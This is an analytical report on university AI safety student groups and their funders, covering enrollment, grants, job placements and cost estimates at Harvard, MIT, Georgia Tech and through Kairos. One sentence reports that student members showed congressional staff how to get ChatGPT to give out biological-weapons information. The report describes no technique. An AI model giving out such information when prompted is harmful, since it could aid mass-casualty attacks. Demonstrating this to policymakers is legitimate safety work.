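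These numbers help show whether FTX's collapse caused the turn to AI safety groups. The organizers described the course around the start of December, when it had already reached its eighth week. The 130 students must therefore have enrolled by early October, over a month before FTX went bankrupt and before ChatGPT existed. Good advertising and a technical subject had attracted them while effective altruism was still rich and fairly respectable.

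The two groups also ran a policy course, paired 20 students with research mentors, and held two retreats with 85 attendees in total. Guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, among others. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week on these programs, and several gave them most of their time. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had earlier rebuilt Stanford's EA group, helped organize the retreats.

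The Harvard team had an office, where members worked, met and held weekly socials. The MIT group met in classrooms around campus and lost many more of its students. Its organizers suspected that the lack of an office was partly to blame, along with a later start, fewer groups of friends joining together, and MIT students' dislike of reading groups. They planned to open an office at MIT in February 2023. Because the two groups differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much the office mattered.

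They also thought they had spent too much effort on newcomers and too little on experienced members. The material students liked most, on how to examine the inside of a neural network, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left. The research programme started only in late October. One organizer guessed that it had six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer thought the programme was useful mostly as training, and had told students that some of the projects probably wouldn't help make AI safer.

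In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had 35 members from the two universities and about 50 other students in its course.

A separate charity, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, came to support both groups. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists four grants, and Open Philanthropy made a fifth for the office:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
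| Outreach and courses, including support for both groups | $387,741 |
| Lease of the Harvard team's office | $151,678 |
| Courses and outreach for Harvard students (November 2023) | $550,000 |
| Running costs of both groups (October 2024) | $1,170,000 |
| Workshop for organizers from various universities | $78,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grants to the neighbouring universities Harvard and MIT, outside its University Organizer Fellowship, total about $2.3 million. That is about two-fifths as much as the $5.9 million it had recommended through the fellowship by April 2024, across more than 100 universities and colleges, although the last large grant to Harvard or MIT came later. Open Philanthropy had no list of favoured universities for the fellowship, but it still favoured Harvard and MIT heavily in its other grants.

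The Harvard team also closely resembled the Campus Centres that CEA had planned for effective altruism, since it had an office, paid support and dozens of committed students.

Both groups later became more selective. The Harvard team, now called the AI Safety Student Team, expects applicants to its technical course to know the basics of machine learning, according to the team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Most participants have come from Harvard, ranging from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. The application to MIT AI Alignment takes about an hour and includes technical questions. The two groups still run a joint weekend retreat every semester.

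### Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, was not a focus university, though CEA had included it in the 2021 pilot of its accelerator. Gaurav Sett founded Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative in 2022.

In the 2024–25 academic year, it received more than 160 applications for its six-week introductory course and ran 16 groups of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that fewer than one in five participants became engaged members, but that over nine in ten engaged members had taken the course. The course was a good way to find committed people if the group had the capacity to teach many who would leave.

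The following year went much better. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, called it an "outlier year", with more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles. The group received applications from students and from people outside the university.

| Course | Applied | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | 58 | 39% |
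| Policy, autumn | 94 | 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Of the 169 people admitted, 72 were graduate students, 70 were undergraduates and 27 were not students. The organizers regretted being so selective in the autumn, when they turned away several strong applicants for lack of room.

About half of those in the technical course stayed to the end, compared with 85% in the policy course. The pattern was the same at Harvard and MIT in 2022, when 14 of 15 people stayed in the policy course. The policy courses were small, so a few committed people could account for the difference. At Georgia Tech, the policy courses also met online more often than the technical ones, which fits poorly with the organizers' view that people stay engaged more easily in person.

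If these rates applied all year, about 100 people finished a course. Fifteen placements would then be 15% of finishers, close to CEA's target of one in six for producing highly engaged EAs, though the two measures are quite different. The placements include people who had joined in earlier years, and some were in paid fellowships lasting only a few months. Members went to MATS, METR (which tests AI models), Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, among others. The organizers did not say how many went to each.

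It is also hard to tell how many of them would have entered the field without the group. Parv Mahajan, one of its success stories, met an organizer at a dinner, joined the team within a week, and later became chief of staff at METR. Glenn Matlin, another, was already a doctoral student with his own research when two organizers invited him to talk about it. He went on to MATS and is starting an organization. By the group's own account, almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship had been interested in AI safety early on. But early interest does not always lead to a job. Matlin credits the course with helping him apply to MATS, according to Georgia Tech, and a reader of the retrospective wrote that the group had introduced them to the subject that became their career.

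Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative was more open than most groups about what had failed. It set up six member-led research projects and expected only two to produce something publishable, both very late. It then encouraged people who had finished the course to try short projects of their own, but nobody continued theirs. In spring 2025 the organizers were hopeful about small groups working through the ARENA exercises, since most of the first eight members planned to become full-time researchers. A year later, only two of about 40 participants were still involved, and the organizers replaced the scheme with two- to three-hour workshops.

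One-to-one meetings had worked better than any of these. The leaders held about four a week with new people and recommended the meetings as probably a group's most neglected tool. They also advised other groups to start on time, order the food properly and check that the QR code works, because students were comparing the groups with employers that had the money to impress them.

Georgia Tech's group also did a lot of policy work. In February 2025 its members went to Washington and showed congressional staff how to get ChatGPT to give out information about biological weapons. About a dozen members spent three weeks writing responses to the federal government's requests for comment on AI. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* warned organizers in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's terms forbid the groups it funds from lobbying, which is why this kind of work suits student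 groups.

The results suggest that a list of universities designed for effective altruism was a poor guide to where AI safety groups would succeed. CEA had looked for future senators and Nobel prize winners, whereas Georgia Tech had a very large number of computer scientists. But its group also had unusually able organizers, and most other groups would not expect to match its best year. A new group at the University of British Columbia hoped to excite one to three students and ended up with more than 50 in its programmes. According to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the effect on the students' careers seemed "significant but not huge".

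### The number of campuses

No two published counts of AI safety groups measure quite the same thing.

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 | Groups with substantial AI safety activities, including EA groups |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same |
| July 2023 | About 20 | Campuses in the United States and Europe where AI safety groups had appeared in the past year and a half |
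| 2024 | About 70 | AI safety university groups |
| July 2026 | 37 | Universities in the American top 100 with an AI safety group |

The first two figures come from the 2022 guide for organizers. Its list for mid-2022 actually has 17 names, nine of them at focus universities. The figure probably falls to 20 in 2023 because the Anchorage Daily News used a narrower definition, counting new AI safety groups. The same article mentions "dozens" of clubs that Open Philanthropy had supported in the past year. The figure of 70 comes from *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of organizers' opinions.

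The best count of university AI safety groups for 2026 is in *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which is trying to start groups at universities without one. It covers only more prestigious American universities, so the worldwide total must be higher. Kairos was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester by then, but one group can have several organizers.

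The initiative's list of priority universities without a group includes Pennsylvania and Swarthmore, which had both been on CEA's list of 17. It also includes New York University, where the Anchorage Daily News had reported a group in 2023. That group had apparently become inactive, as Stanford's EA group did in 2016.

### Academic standards and unsympathetic professors

Paul Edwards was one of the sharper critics of the student movement, although Open Philanthropy had funded his teaching. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI would wipe out humanity. He thought AI could not do this in the next 20 or 30 years because too many humans were "in the loop".

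Edwards objected mainly to how the field judged ideas. Researchers posted their work on online forums and revised it in response to comments, which served as a kind of peer review. He admired the clear writing but thought the process lacked the precision of expert review and had created "an alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

This was a fair description of much of the reading in 2022. The Harvard and MIT groups partly avoided the problem by having doctoral students lead discussions, though even a good discussion leader may not be able to replace a sceptical referee. Universities have since taken on more of the teaching. Edwards himself noted that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as a regular class in Stanford's computer science department. At Harvard, Barak taught a graduate course on AI alignment and safety that required proofs, probability and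 machine learning (Barak, 2025). It had 65 students, and the 35 who gave it an overall rating averaged 4.43 out of 5, against a departmental average of 3.99 (Harvard, 2025). Members of Georgia Tech's group published 13 papers in two years at leading conferences, which use expert reviewers.

Stanford's recruitment plan had made the separation worse. Mukobi proposed to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not think the problem worth working on, though he would still ask them for a few minutes at the start of a class. He worried that a new group could easily get a bad name among academics, and meant the policy to last until the group had a better reputation. This caution was understandable in a student, but it kept the group away from the people best able to find mistakes in what it was teaching, and the plan looked bad when a newspaper quoted it.

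In 2024, however, organizers agreed that most large groups were doing too little to reach faculty. By 2025, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* suggested that organizers visit the office hours of professors who did not answer emails. This was partly because AI might transform the world within a few years, and a professor or doctoral student could contribute sooner than a first-year undergraduate. One reader doubted this, saying that people with little experience had often produced some of the field's best work.

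Georgia Tech's organizers tried hardest to involve faculty. In April 2025 they ran a half-day simulation for professors of an AI crisis with cyberattacks and a possible biological attack (Georgia Tech, *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*). Senior professors came, even if they thought the game's conditions were ridiculous. The following year the group met individually with about eight new professors. At least six faculty members verbally agreed to contribute to an AI safety research centre, and the group got a free conference room. Professors might have been less welcoming in 2022, before ChatGPT, so this doesn't prove that Mukobi was wrong at the time.

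### Present-day harms

Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's work on ethical AI, said that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms that were already happening, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and AI models that copy artists' work without paying them.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, agreed that problems such as algorithmic racism needed a strong response. He said that they and the larger dangers had the same root cause, which was AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He added that few others were working on the larger dangers because they seemed speculative, as pandemics had before the coronavirus.

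Levine's answer works better for the mortgages than for the artists. A lender presumably doesn't intend its software to discriminate, but a company that trains a model on other people's pictures does so deliberately. The model then works as planned, so better alignment would not help the artists. His point about neglect is stronger, at least for 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritize the subject, but it was weaker by 2023, when AI risk was in the news every week.

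Neither side had evidence about what students would have done without AI safety groups. A student who joined one might otherwise have worked on algorithmic bias, but might just as well have gone into finance. In 2024 organizers overwhelmingly favoured working with AI ethics clubs on their campuses, for example by advertising each other's events. They were more wary of joint introductory courses, which they thought could dilute their focus.

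### What to tell students

*AI Safety University Organizing* draws on the experience of organizers from 13 groups. About 15 of these organizers voted on a list of claims at a workshop in August 2024. Some split their votes, so the results include half votes.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
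| A group should admit fewer than half of applicants to its introductory course | 9 | 2 |
| A group should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Students should do the reading during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Research projects are generally good after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| A group can share socials or working sessions with the EA group | 3.5 | 9 |

The first two results look inconsistent, since nearly everyone wanted to mention catastrophe but most rejected being as truthful as possible about it. Bad wording is a likelier explanation than opposition to honesty. The second claim combined honesty with gloom, and organizers who voted against it may have objected only to the gloom. Still, opinion had changed since 2022, when the guide for organizers suggested leaving "existential risk" out of publicity to seem more mainstream.

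The vote on research was close because few groups had done it well. Some organizers argued that universities already offer undergraduates a better first research experience, and that groups should send members to programmes such as SPAR. A member of Chicago's group disagreed in a comment on Georgia Tech's 2025 report, arguing that SPAR had become so competitive that a promising first-year student would probably not get in, and that a group could give that student a start.

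Organizers also disagreed about how closely to associate AI safety groups with effective altruism. Mukobi left both EA and longtermism out of the email that advertised Stanford's first seminar. He believed people could work on AI safety without sharing an EA outlook, and that some suitable students found effective altruism off-putting. The 2022 guide also said the name would mean little to a computer science student, but that this didn't matter much overall. By 2024 some organizers wanted more distance between EA and AI safety groups, because each might put off people who would have liked the other and because EA's reputation could damage AI safety. Others thought the two groups motivated each other's members and worked well together, particularly when they had the same organizers. One compromise was to hold occasional joint events but no regular ones.

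It seems reasonable for an invitation to an AI seminar not to mention effective altruism, since a student can judge the arguments about AI without it. The omission is harder to defend if the student later goes on a retreat, meets several funders and only then learns how many of them belong to the movement. A group could avoid this by naming its funder on its website and answering questions about EA plainly. Mukobi was willing to discuss EA, and when the reporter told him that some people considered it cultish, he said he understood the concern.

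## Kairos and the spread of AI safety groups, 2024 to 2026

Kairos, which now provides most of the support for AI safety groups, began as a project inside CEA. By late 2023, CEA's groups team had spent two semesters pairing AI safety organizers with mentors, because no other organization specialized in helping them. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) proposed building up this work at CEA for about six months and then making it independent.

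Agustín Covarrubias wanted AI safety groups to get as much help as CEA gave EA groups, plus help that only AI safety groups needed, such as technical training. He also wanted the project to have its own name and website, because many potential organizers might have no connection to effective altruism. He planned to spend the first month working with the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT to learn what had worked and win their support. The plan covered advice and events but not money, which Open Philanthropy was already providing.

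Covarrubias and Topaz announced Kairos in October 2024 (*Introducing Kairos*, 2024). It took over SPAR, a part-time research programme, and CEA's mentoring scheme, now called the Fieldbuilder Support Program. Open Philanthropy recommended $886,285 for Kairos's work with AI safety groups and another $195,000 for general support, according to Good Ventures. In early 2025 Kairos had a network of about 50 groups and was hiring its third employee.

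In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed Kairos responsibility for funding AI safety groups. Kairos had gone from a planning document to the main funder of these groups in 19 months, although the money still came from the same donor.

### The Pathfinder Fellowship

Kairos combined its mentoring scheme and Open Philanthropy's grants in the Pathfinder Fellowship. According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, students anywhere can apply if they lead or plan to found an AI safety group and know enough to explain the main concerns to a beginner. Their groups can focus on technical research, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Kairos refers EA groups to CEA.

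Each organizer applies separately. The autumn 2026 form took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*. Applications closed on 28 July, and Kairos promised decisions by 3 August, usually without an interview. The short process is convenient for students, but it means Kairos decides whom to support largely based on an hour's work.

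Kairos pairs each fellow with a mentor who has usually organized a group for at least a year. They have an hour-long call each week for three weeks, then talk monthly or bimonthly for the rest of the semester. Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* offers mentors $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing. Some "senior mentors" take on four or more organizers, and Kairos considers them a major part of the programme's value.

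This is a cheap way to support many groups, but it provides less contact than the weekly calls that proved disappointing for CEA's Campus Specialists. Pathfinder's mentors have at least run a group recently.

*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) explained how Kairos would fund student groups. Each group gets $500 to start with, then more according to a budget that the organizer drafts with the mentor's help. Most student groups are not legal entities, so Kairos uses fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity, in this case the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), takes responsibility for a group's money. Organizers receive a payment card with a spending limit, whereas under Open Philanthropy the money had gone into their own bank accounts. The card simplifies their taxes and makes it easier to see what they buy.

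Kairos kept the amount of funding and the standard for receiving it close to Open Philanthropy's. Some graduate students can also get a stipend, but undergraduates still organize without pay.

Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which covers a group's general budget or a single activity, such as a hackathon. In *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, Kairos promised to process spring 2026 applications by 2 February if they arrived by 23 November. It also asked when organizers needed the money, and its sample answer was a "hard deadline Jan 15" to prepare for a clubs fair. An organizer with that deadline could have applied by 23 November and still received the money too late.

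Applicants choose whether Kairos may share their data with organizations that are recruiting, and refusing doesn't affect the decision on their application. Kairos later began building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and job applicants that it hopes employers across the field will search. A student who starts a campus group can therefore also become a candidate for AI safety jobs.

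### Counting organizers and groups

Kairos's figures measure different things, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 50 groups | The network that Kairos supported |
| Autumn 2025 | 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries | One round of Pathfinder |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 100 groups | The worldwide network |
| September 2026 | Nearly 100 groups | The worldwide network |
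| 2026 | More than 100 organizers a semester | Pathfinder |

Kairos reports that Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Part of this growth came from the handover in July 2025. Before then, organizers went to Kairos for advice and to Open Philanthropy for money, so many groups did not need Kairos. Afterwards, AI safety groups that wanted money from the main funder had to apply to Kairos.

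The number of groups grew more slowly. In autumn 2025 Kairos wrote that it was helping to expand the network "from a few dozen to nearly 100". It used nearly the same words a year later, so either the number hardly changed in that year or Kairos reused its earlier wording. The starting point is also uncertain, since *AI Safety University Organizing* counted about 70 groups in 2024. If that count was right, the network grew by about 40% under Kairos.

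The autumn 2025 round had about 1.3 organizers per university. At that ratio, 100 organizers would come from nearly 80 universities. Kairos has not published a list of these universities or the amount each group receives, so it is unclear whether a few well-known groups get most of the money.

### The $50 million grant

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, one of its largest commitments to AI safety field-building and over 40 times the total of the two earlier grants. At $25 million a year, the grant was more than CEA spent on all its operations in 2025. Kairos had grown from three people in January 2026 to 12 and hoped to reach 18 by the end of the year, still far fewer than CEA had.

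Most of the grant is probably for work other than groups, including research programmes, workshops and a new incubator for organizations. A Kairos job advertisement, *Head of Groups*, mentions $9.5 million for AI safety groups over the next two years. If this money is part of the same grant, groups will get 19% of the total.

Split among 100 groups over two years, $9.5 million comes to $47,500 a year for each group. In early 2025, groups typically asked Open Philanthropy for $2,000 to $10,000 a year. Even at $10,000 a year each, the money would fund 475 groups. Kairos must therefore expect to support many more groups, give them much larger budgets, or spend some of the money on people who work with several groups at once.

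Its plans suggest a mixture of these. Kairos wants to:

- hire a team to work on groups full-time;
- pay regional organizers who each serve a number of groups;
- start new groups at top universities;
- arrange residencies where organizers learn from one another;
- support more events that students run themselves.

The job advertisement also mentions "focused support for top universities" and much more practical help for the strongest groups. Kairos had not settled all of this, and the new head of groups would decide what to pursue.

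Regional organizers are a compromise between CEA's Campus Specialists, who each worked on one campus, and mentors on video calls. An organizer who covers Boston or northern California could visit every group in the area, notice when a leader was about to graduate and look for a successor, which would help with a turnover problem that money alone has never solved. This would work less well where groups are far apart, as many are outside the United States and western Europe.

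Coefficient Giving also influenced these plans. Kairos thanked the funder's capacity-building team, and Asya Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy". Coefficient Giving no longer chose individual groups, but it still had a say in what kind of groups would receive money.

One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was spreading itself thin and might be overestimating how easily it could recognize success in so many new areas. CEA had closed its Campus Specialist programme mainly because its groups team was overstretched, which supports this concern. Kairos has about a dozen people for at least seven programmes and teams, some of them new. But it has two years of secure funding, which CEA's community-building programmes often lacked.

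### Eighty people in AI safety jobs

Kairos says that around 80 people have taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programmes. Staff collected the records of past participants, had an AI agent look up where they now worked, and checked each case by hand. They counted only people at organizations they considered "mission-aligned" in AI safety or policy. Kairos called the result a conservative estimate.

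The figure could easily understate how many people got such jobs. The agent may have missed people with little information online, and it would not have counted anyone who took a job and then left it. Many participants had also finished too recently to have found work. Kairos said it had trained more than 1,200 people, so about one in 15 had a qualifying job.

The number is much less informative about campus groups, because it covers all of Kairos's programmes and most participants came through SPAR. At one point Kairos reported more than 800 people in SPAR and 120 organizers in its group programmes. If organizers and researchers had found jobs at the same rate, organizers would account for about ten of the 80. Ordinary group members would be counted only if they had also joined a Kairos programme. Georgia Tech's group alone reported more than 15 placements in its best year, though some were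 short fellowships. The estimate may therefore leave out most of what the groups achieved, and it can't show whether they deserve more money.

It is harder to say how many of the 80 would have found such work without Kairos. Kairos believes it was the main cause in a large fraction of cases. It points out that its programmes reach people early, that many participants had not dealt with any other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable kinds of evidence, but Kairos published neither the survey results nor the fraction. Pathfinder also requires applicants to have a strong interest in AI safety from the start. A student willing to found a group and spend an hour applying for help is already much more likely than most to look for a job in the field.

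Kairos could fairly easily test whether its programmes made a difference. It has the names of the people it rejected, so the same agent could look up those who only just missed a place. If 6% of them had AI safety jobs, compared with 7% of participants, the programmes would have made little difference. If only 1% did, Kairos would have a strong case that the programmes had helped. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because those who got in were presumably slightly better candidates, but it would be more informative than asking participants what had helped them.

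If Kairos placed another 80 people over the next two years, its new $50 million grant would come to $625,000 per person, or $1.25 million per additional person if half of them would have entered the field anyway. To reach the $150,000 per person that Open Philanthropy used as a guideline in its 2020 survey, Kairos would need to bring in about 333 people who would not otherwise have entered the field. These figures overstate the cost per person, because some of the money will pay for new organizations and other projects, and a funder with more money may now value each person at more than $150,000. Even so, the calculation suggests that to justify the grant, the programmes must grow a great deal or their best participants must be extremely valuable.

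A commenter on the announcement asked whether more safety researchers would help AI companies move faster. Someone who ran an AI safety group gave the same answer Gabriel Mukobi had given at Stanford, that safety has so few researchers that training one is worthwhile even if it also means training one person who improves AI systems. The commenter then imagined that companies needed one safety researcher for every nine people improving their systems. If there were plenty of candidates for the nine well-paid jobs, a shortage of safety researchers would hold the companies back, and training more would let them move faster.

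The answer depends on which jobs people take. A researcher who tests models for a government is less likely to speed up an AI company than one who makes the company's product reliable enough to sell. Kairos did not say how many of the 80 worked at AI companies, so the argument cannot be settled from its figure. The group organizer said that Kairos screens applicants for their motives and helps them think about whether to work at AI companies. The commenter wanted a programme that would encourage people to leave if they thought they were making things worse.

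### The time before a student contributes

When Kairos began, it estimated that its best participants would need one to three years to have an impact. It now puts this at five to nine months. Kairos thinks the main reason is urgency. More people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, moves that Kairos calls "highly risky".

For people who expect advanced AI soon, this could decide whether student groups are worth funding. The table shows how long a student could work on AI safety before advanced AI arrived, depending on how long they first needed to prepare.

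| Time until advanced AI | Student needs 3 years | Student needs 1 year | Student needs 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | None | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9 years | 9.4 years |

The faster estimate would matter little to someone who expects advanced AI in ten years, since it adds at most about a third to the student's working time. Someone who expects it in three years would think a student who needs three years to start work is too late to help, but that one who needs seven months is a good investment. The worry that students would start too late, which CEA had acknowledged in 2021, led Kairos to consider moving much of its work elsewhere. The new estimate is one of Kairos's main reasons for spending more on university groups.

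The estimate of how quickly participants contribute covers only those Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. With about 500 people in a SPAR round and 100 organizers in a Pathfinder round, that is roughly one participant in eight.

Choosing the best participants can also make the time to find a job look shorter than it is. If staff regard people as promising partly because they found jobs quickly, the promising people will be fast by definition. SPAR also received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and the best 10% of a larger pool may have more experience when they start. The average time would then fall even if no individual moved faster.

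Recent participants create a further problem, because only those who moved quickly have had time to start work. Suppose that ten people join in January and start work after 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 months, an average of about 19 months. After nine months, only three have started, and their average is six months. Counting only people with jobs would therefore make the programme look much faster than it is. Kairos may have allowed for this, but it mentioned only "different lines of evidence" and did not define when impact begins.

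There is little else to check the estimate against. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material published on hiring in the field by April 2026, found many gaps and noted that the only available sources were often outdated or unreliable. It is plausible that people now move faster, because AI is advancing quickly and the field has more money and jobs, but we would need much better evidence to conclude that the time has fallen from years to months for participants in general.

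Even if the estimate is right, it is not clearly a reason to fund more groups. A funder that expects advanced AI within three years and knows that one participant in eight is fast might prefer to find those people directly, perhaps among graduate students. For that funder, groups are worth the money only if the fast students would not have appeared without them. Students who leave university early also risk giving up a degree to gain a year or two, if advanced AI takes ten years to arrive.

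### The AI Safety Seeding Initiative

Kairos could help only students who applied to it. A student at a university with no group had to hear about AI safety some other way, find out about Pathfinder and be willing to start a group, often alone. In July 2026 Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who had both founded groups, launched the Kairos-funded AI Safety Seeding Initiative to look for such students.

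The AI Safety Seeding Initiative found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Even among the top 30, about 200,000 students attended universities without a group. The initiative assumes that many of these universities already have a student who could run a group but has never thought of it, doesn't know that help is available, or is put off by the work and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus.

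Its method has four steps:

1. **Search:** Staff look through LinkedIn, Reddit, forums and chat groups, and ask people to refer students, even if the chance of success is low.
2. **Call:** They talk to each student for about 20 minutes and judge motivation, knowledge, initiative and free time.
3. **Preparation:** They help the student find co-founders, build a website, plan the semester and apply to Pathfinder.
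4. **Further help:** For especially promising groups, they offer advice or do some of the organizing themselves, possibly with volunteers from other groups.

This reverses the usual procedure, in which CEA and Open Philanthropy mostly waited for organizers to apply. Searching LinkedIn can reach students whom nobody in the movement knows, while referrals from readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong are more likely to find students who already have friends in it.

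The initiative's priority list has 36 universities and colleges:

| Type | Places |
|---|---|
| Private universities | Duke, Pennsylvania, Vanderbilt, New York University, Johns Hopkins, Notre Dame, Emory, Southern California, Tulane, Wake Forest, Boston College, Northeastern, Miami, Brigham Young |
| Public universities | North Carolina, Texas A&M, Ohio State, UC Davis, Georgia, William & Mary, Virginia Tech, North Carolina State, Penn State, Michigan State |
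| Historically black institutions | Howard, Spelman |
| Liberal arts colleges | Harvey Mudd, Pomona, Claremont McKenna, Swarthmore, Williams, Barnard, Carleton, Wellesley, Bowdoin, Grinnell |

In one way this is the old strategy applied to the next tier of universities. The initiative started from a ranking of American universities and looked for gaps near the top. Of CEA's American focus universities, only Pennsylvania and Swarthmore are on the list, presumably because the others already have groups. Most of the listed universities are still selective, and all are in the United States. Chin and Rodskog said they chose American universities because their time was limited and they knew American campuses, and that they were moving towards working in other countries. They also accept referrals from universities not on the list.

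But the reasoning differs from CEA's in 2021. CEA wanted to put more staff and money into the universities with the most promising students, including some that already had strong groups, while the Seeding Initiative looks for universities that have no group. The first group at Duke may well add more than another organizer at Harvard, where an interested student can already join a course. A funder could accept this argument without believing that Duke's students are as promising as Harvard's.

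The list also includes large public universities of the kind CEA's critics had wanted, such as Penn State. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as examples of strong groups outside the most prestigious universities. If a good founder can build a strong group there, a university's rank should matter less than whether it has such a person. Size should also matter, because an introductory course for 20 people would need more than 1% of the students at Grinnell, which has fewer than 2,000, but a much smaller share at Texas A&M, which has more than 70,000.

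Pathfinder has spread more widely than the list. If Kairos's figure of nearly 100 groups and the initiative's figure of 37 count the same kind of group, more than half of all AI safety groups are outside the American top 100. Students at those places mostly came forward on their own, and some have made good use of the help. Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* quotes an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, as saying that the group there probably wouldn't exist without the programme. Kairos chose that testimonial for its website, so it is not typical evidence, but the group would have been on neither CEA's list nor the initiative's.

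An early result came at the University of Pennsylvania, where the AI safety group had been quite active until late 2024 and then lapsed. In 2026 two students about to start their second year revived it with two mentors and money from Pathfinder, according to *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, which one of them wrote. They were still trying to recover the old group's email account and data. The student who wrote the piece thanked the Seeding Initiative for pushing them to start, but also thanked people at EA conferences who had told the student to do it, so the initiative deserves only part of the credit.

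Pennsylvania was a fairly easy case. It had an active EA group to recruit from, a research centre on trustworthy AI and strong student interest in AI. A commenter had tried and failed to find people to start EA groups at nearby Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore. Students may be more willing to start a group about AI, but some of the 36 campuses may have nobody ready to do so.

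## Courses, workshops and research programmes open beyond the campus

A student at a university without an AI safety group can take a free online course, work remotely with a research mentor or apply to a workshop. Most of these programmes accept applications from anyone, and many participants left university years ago. But the programmes mostly grew out of groups at a few selective universities.

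### Online courses

In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group that read papers. Some members knew a lot about machine learning and others very little, and newcomers who felt they couldn't keep up tended not to come back. Richard Ngo put together the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum in response, and ten leaders of AI safety groups tested it early in 2021. When EA Cambridge ran the course online for a wider public that summer, its organizer expected about 50 applications and got more than 250.

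EA Cambridge accepted 168 people to its online course, most of them from outside Britain, and put them in groups of about five with similar technical knowledge. About 120 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Lockdowns may have made an online course unusually attractive that year. CEA runs its free introductory EA course online in much the same way, for people with no EA group nearby.

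The team behind the AI safety course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a foundation, so that it could focus solely on courses, according to Bernardi in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*. Open Philanthropy later listed BlueDot among the training programmes it had funded. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that over 10,000 people have taken its courses and that it has raised $71 million. It has also given $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

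BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course* has the most useful evidence on results. That year 450 people applied and 342 received places, at a cost of roughly £440 each. Staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they joined, and that 123 were doing so more or less full-time by early 2024. Of the 105 who had entered the field since joining, 85 had already wanted to. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered without the course.

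The whole course therefore cost about £150,000, which comes to £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of Open Philanthropy's $150,000 guideline, though that guideline was for people with unusually promising careers. The estimate leaves out anything other organizations spent training the same people. ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans without the course.

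Jones (2024) explained in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that BlueDot selected people mainly by their answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals. Staff gave each application an overall grade from "strong no" to "strong yes". The grades did not predict much. Among participants with the top grade, 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest. However, discussion leaders picked out 11% of the top-graded participants and only 5% of the rest.

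Attendance differed more clearly by career stage:

| Participants | Average sessions attended | Average absences |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| High-school students | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Jones planned to give doctoral students higher priority in the next round and undergraduates lower priority, since 27% of the doctoral students had produced high-quality projects. This is nearly the opposite of CEA's argument for recruiting at universities, which was that undergraduates are still choosing what to do. Both can be right, because Jones measured attendance and projects over a few months, whereas CEA cared about careers that might begin years later.

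Applicants also had to explain what they would do with the course. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) attributes 54% of rejections in one round to a vague "path to impact" and another 35% to misunderstanding what the course was for. Someone who had spent a term in an AI safety group would probably have avoided both problems more easily.

### Research with a mentor: SPAR and MATS

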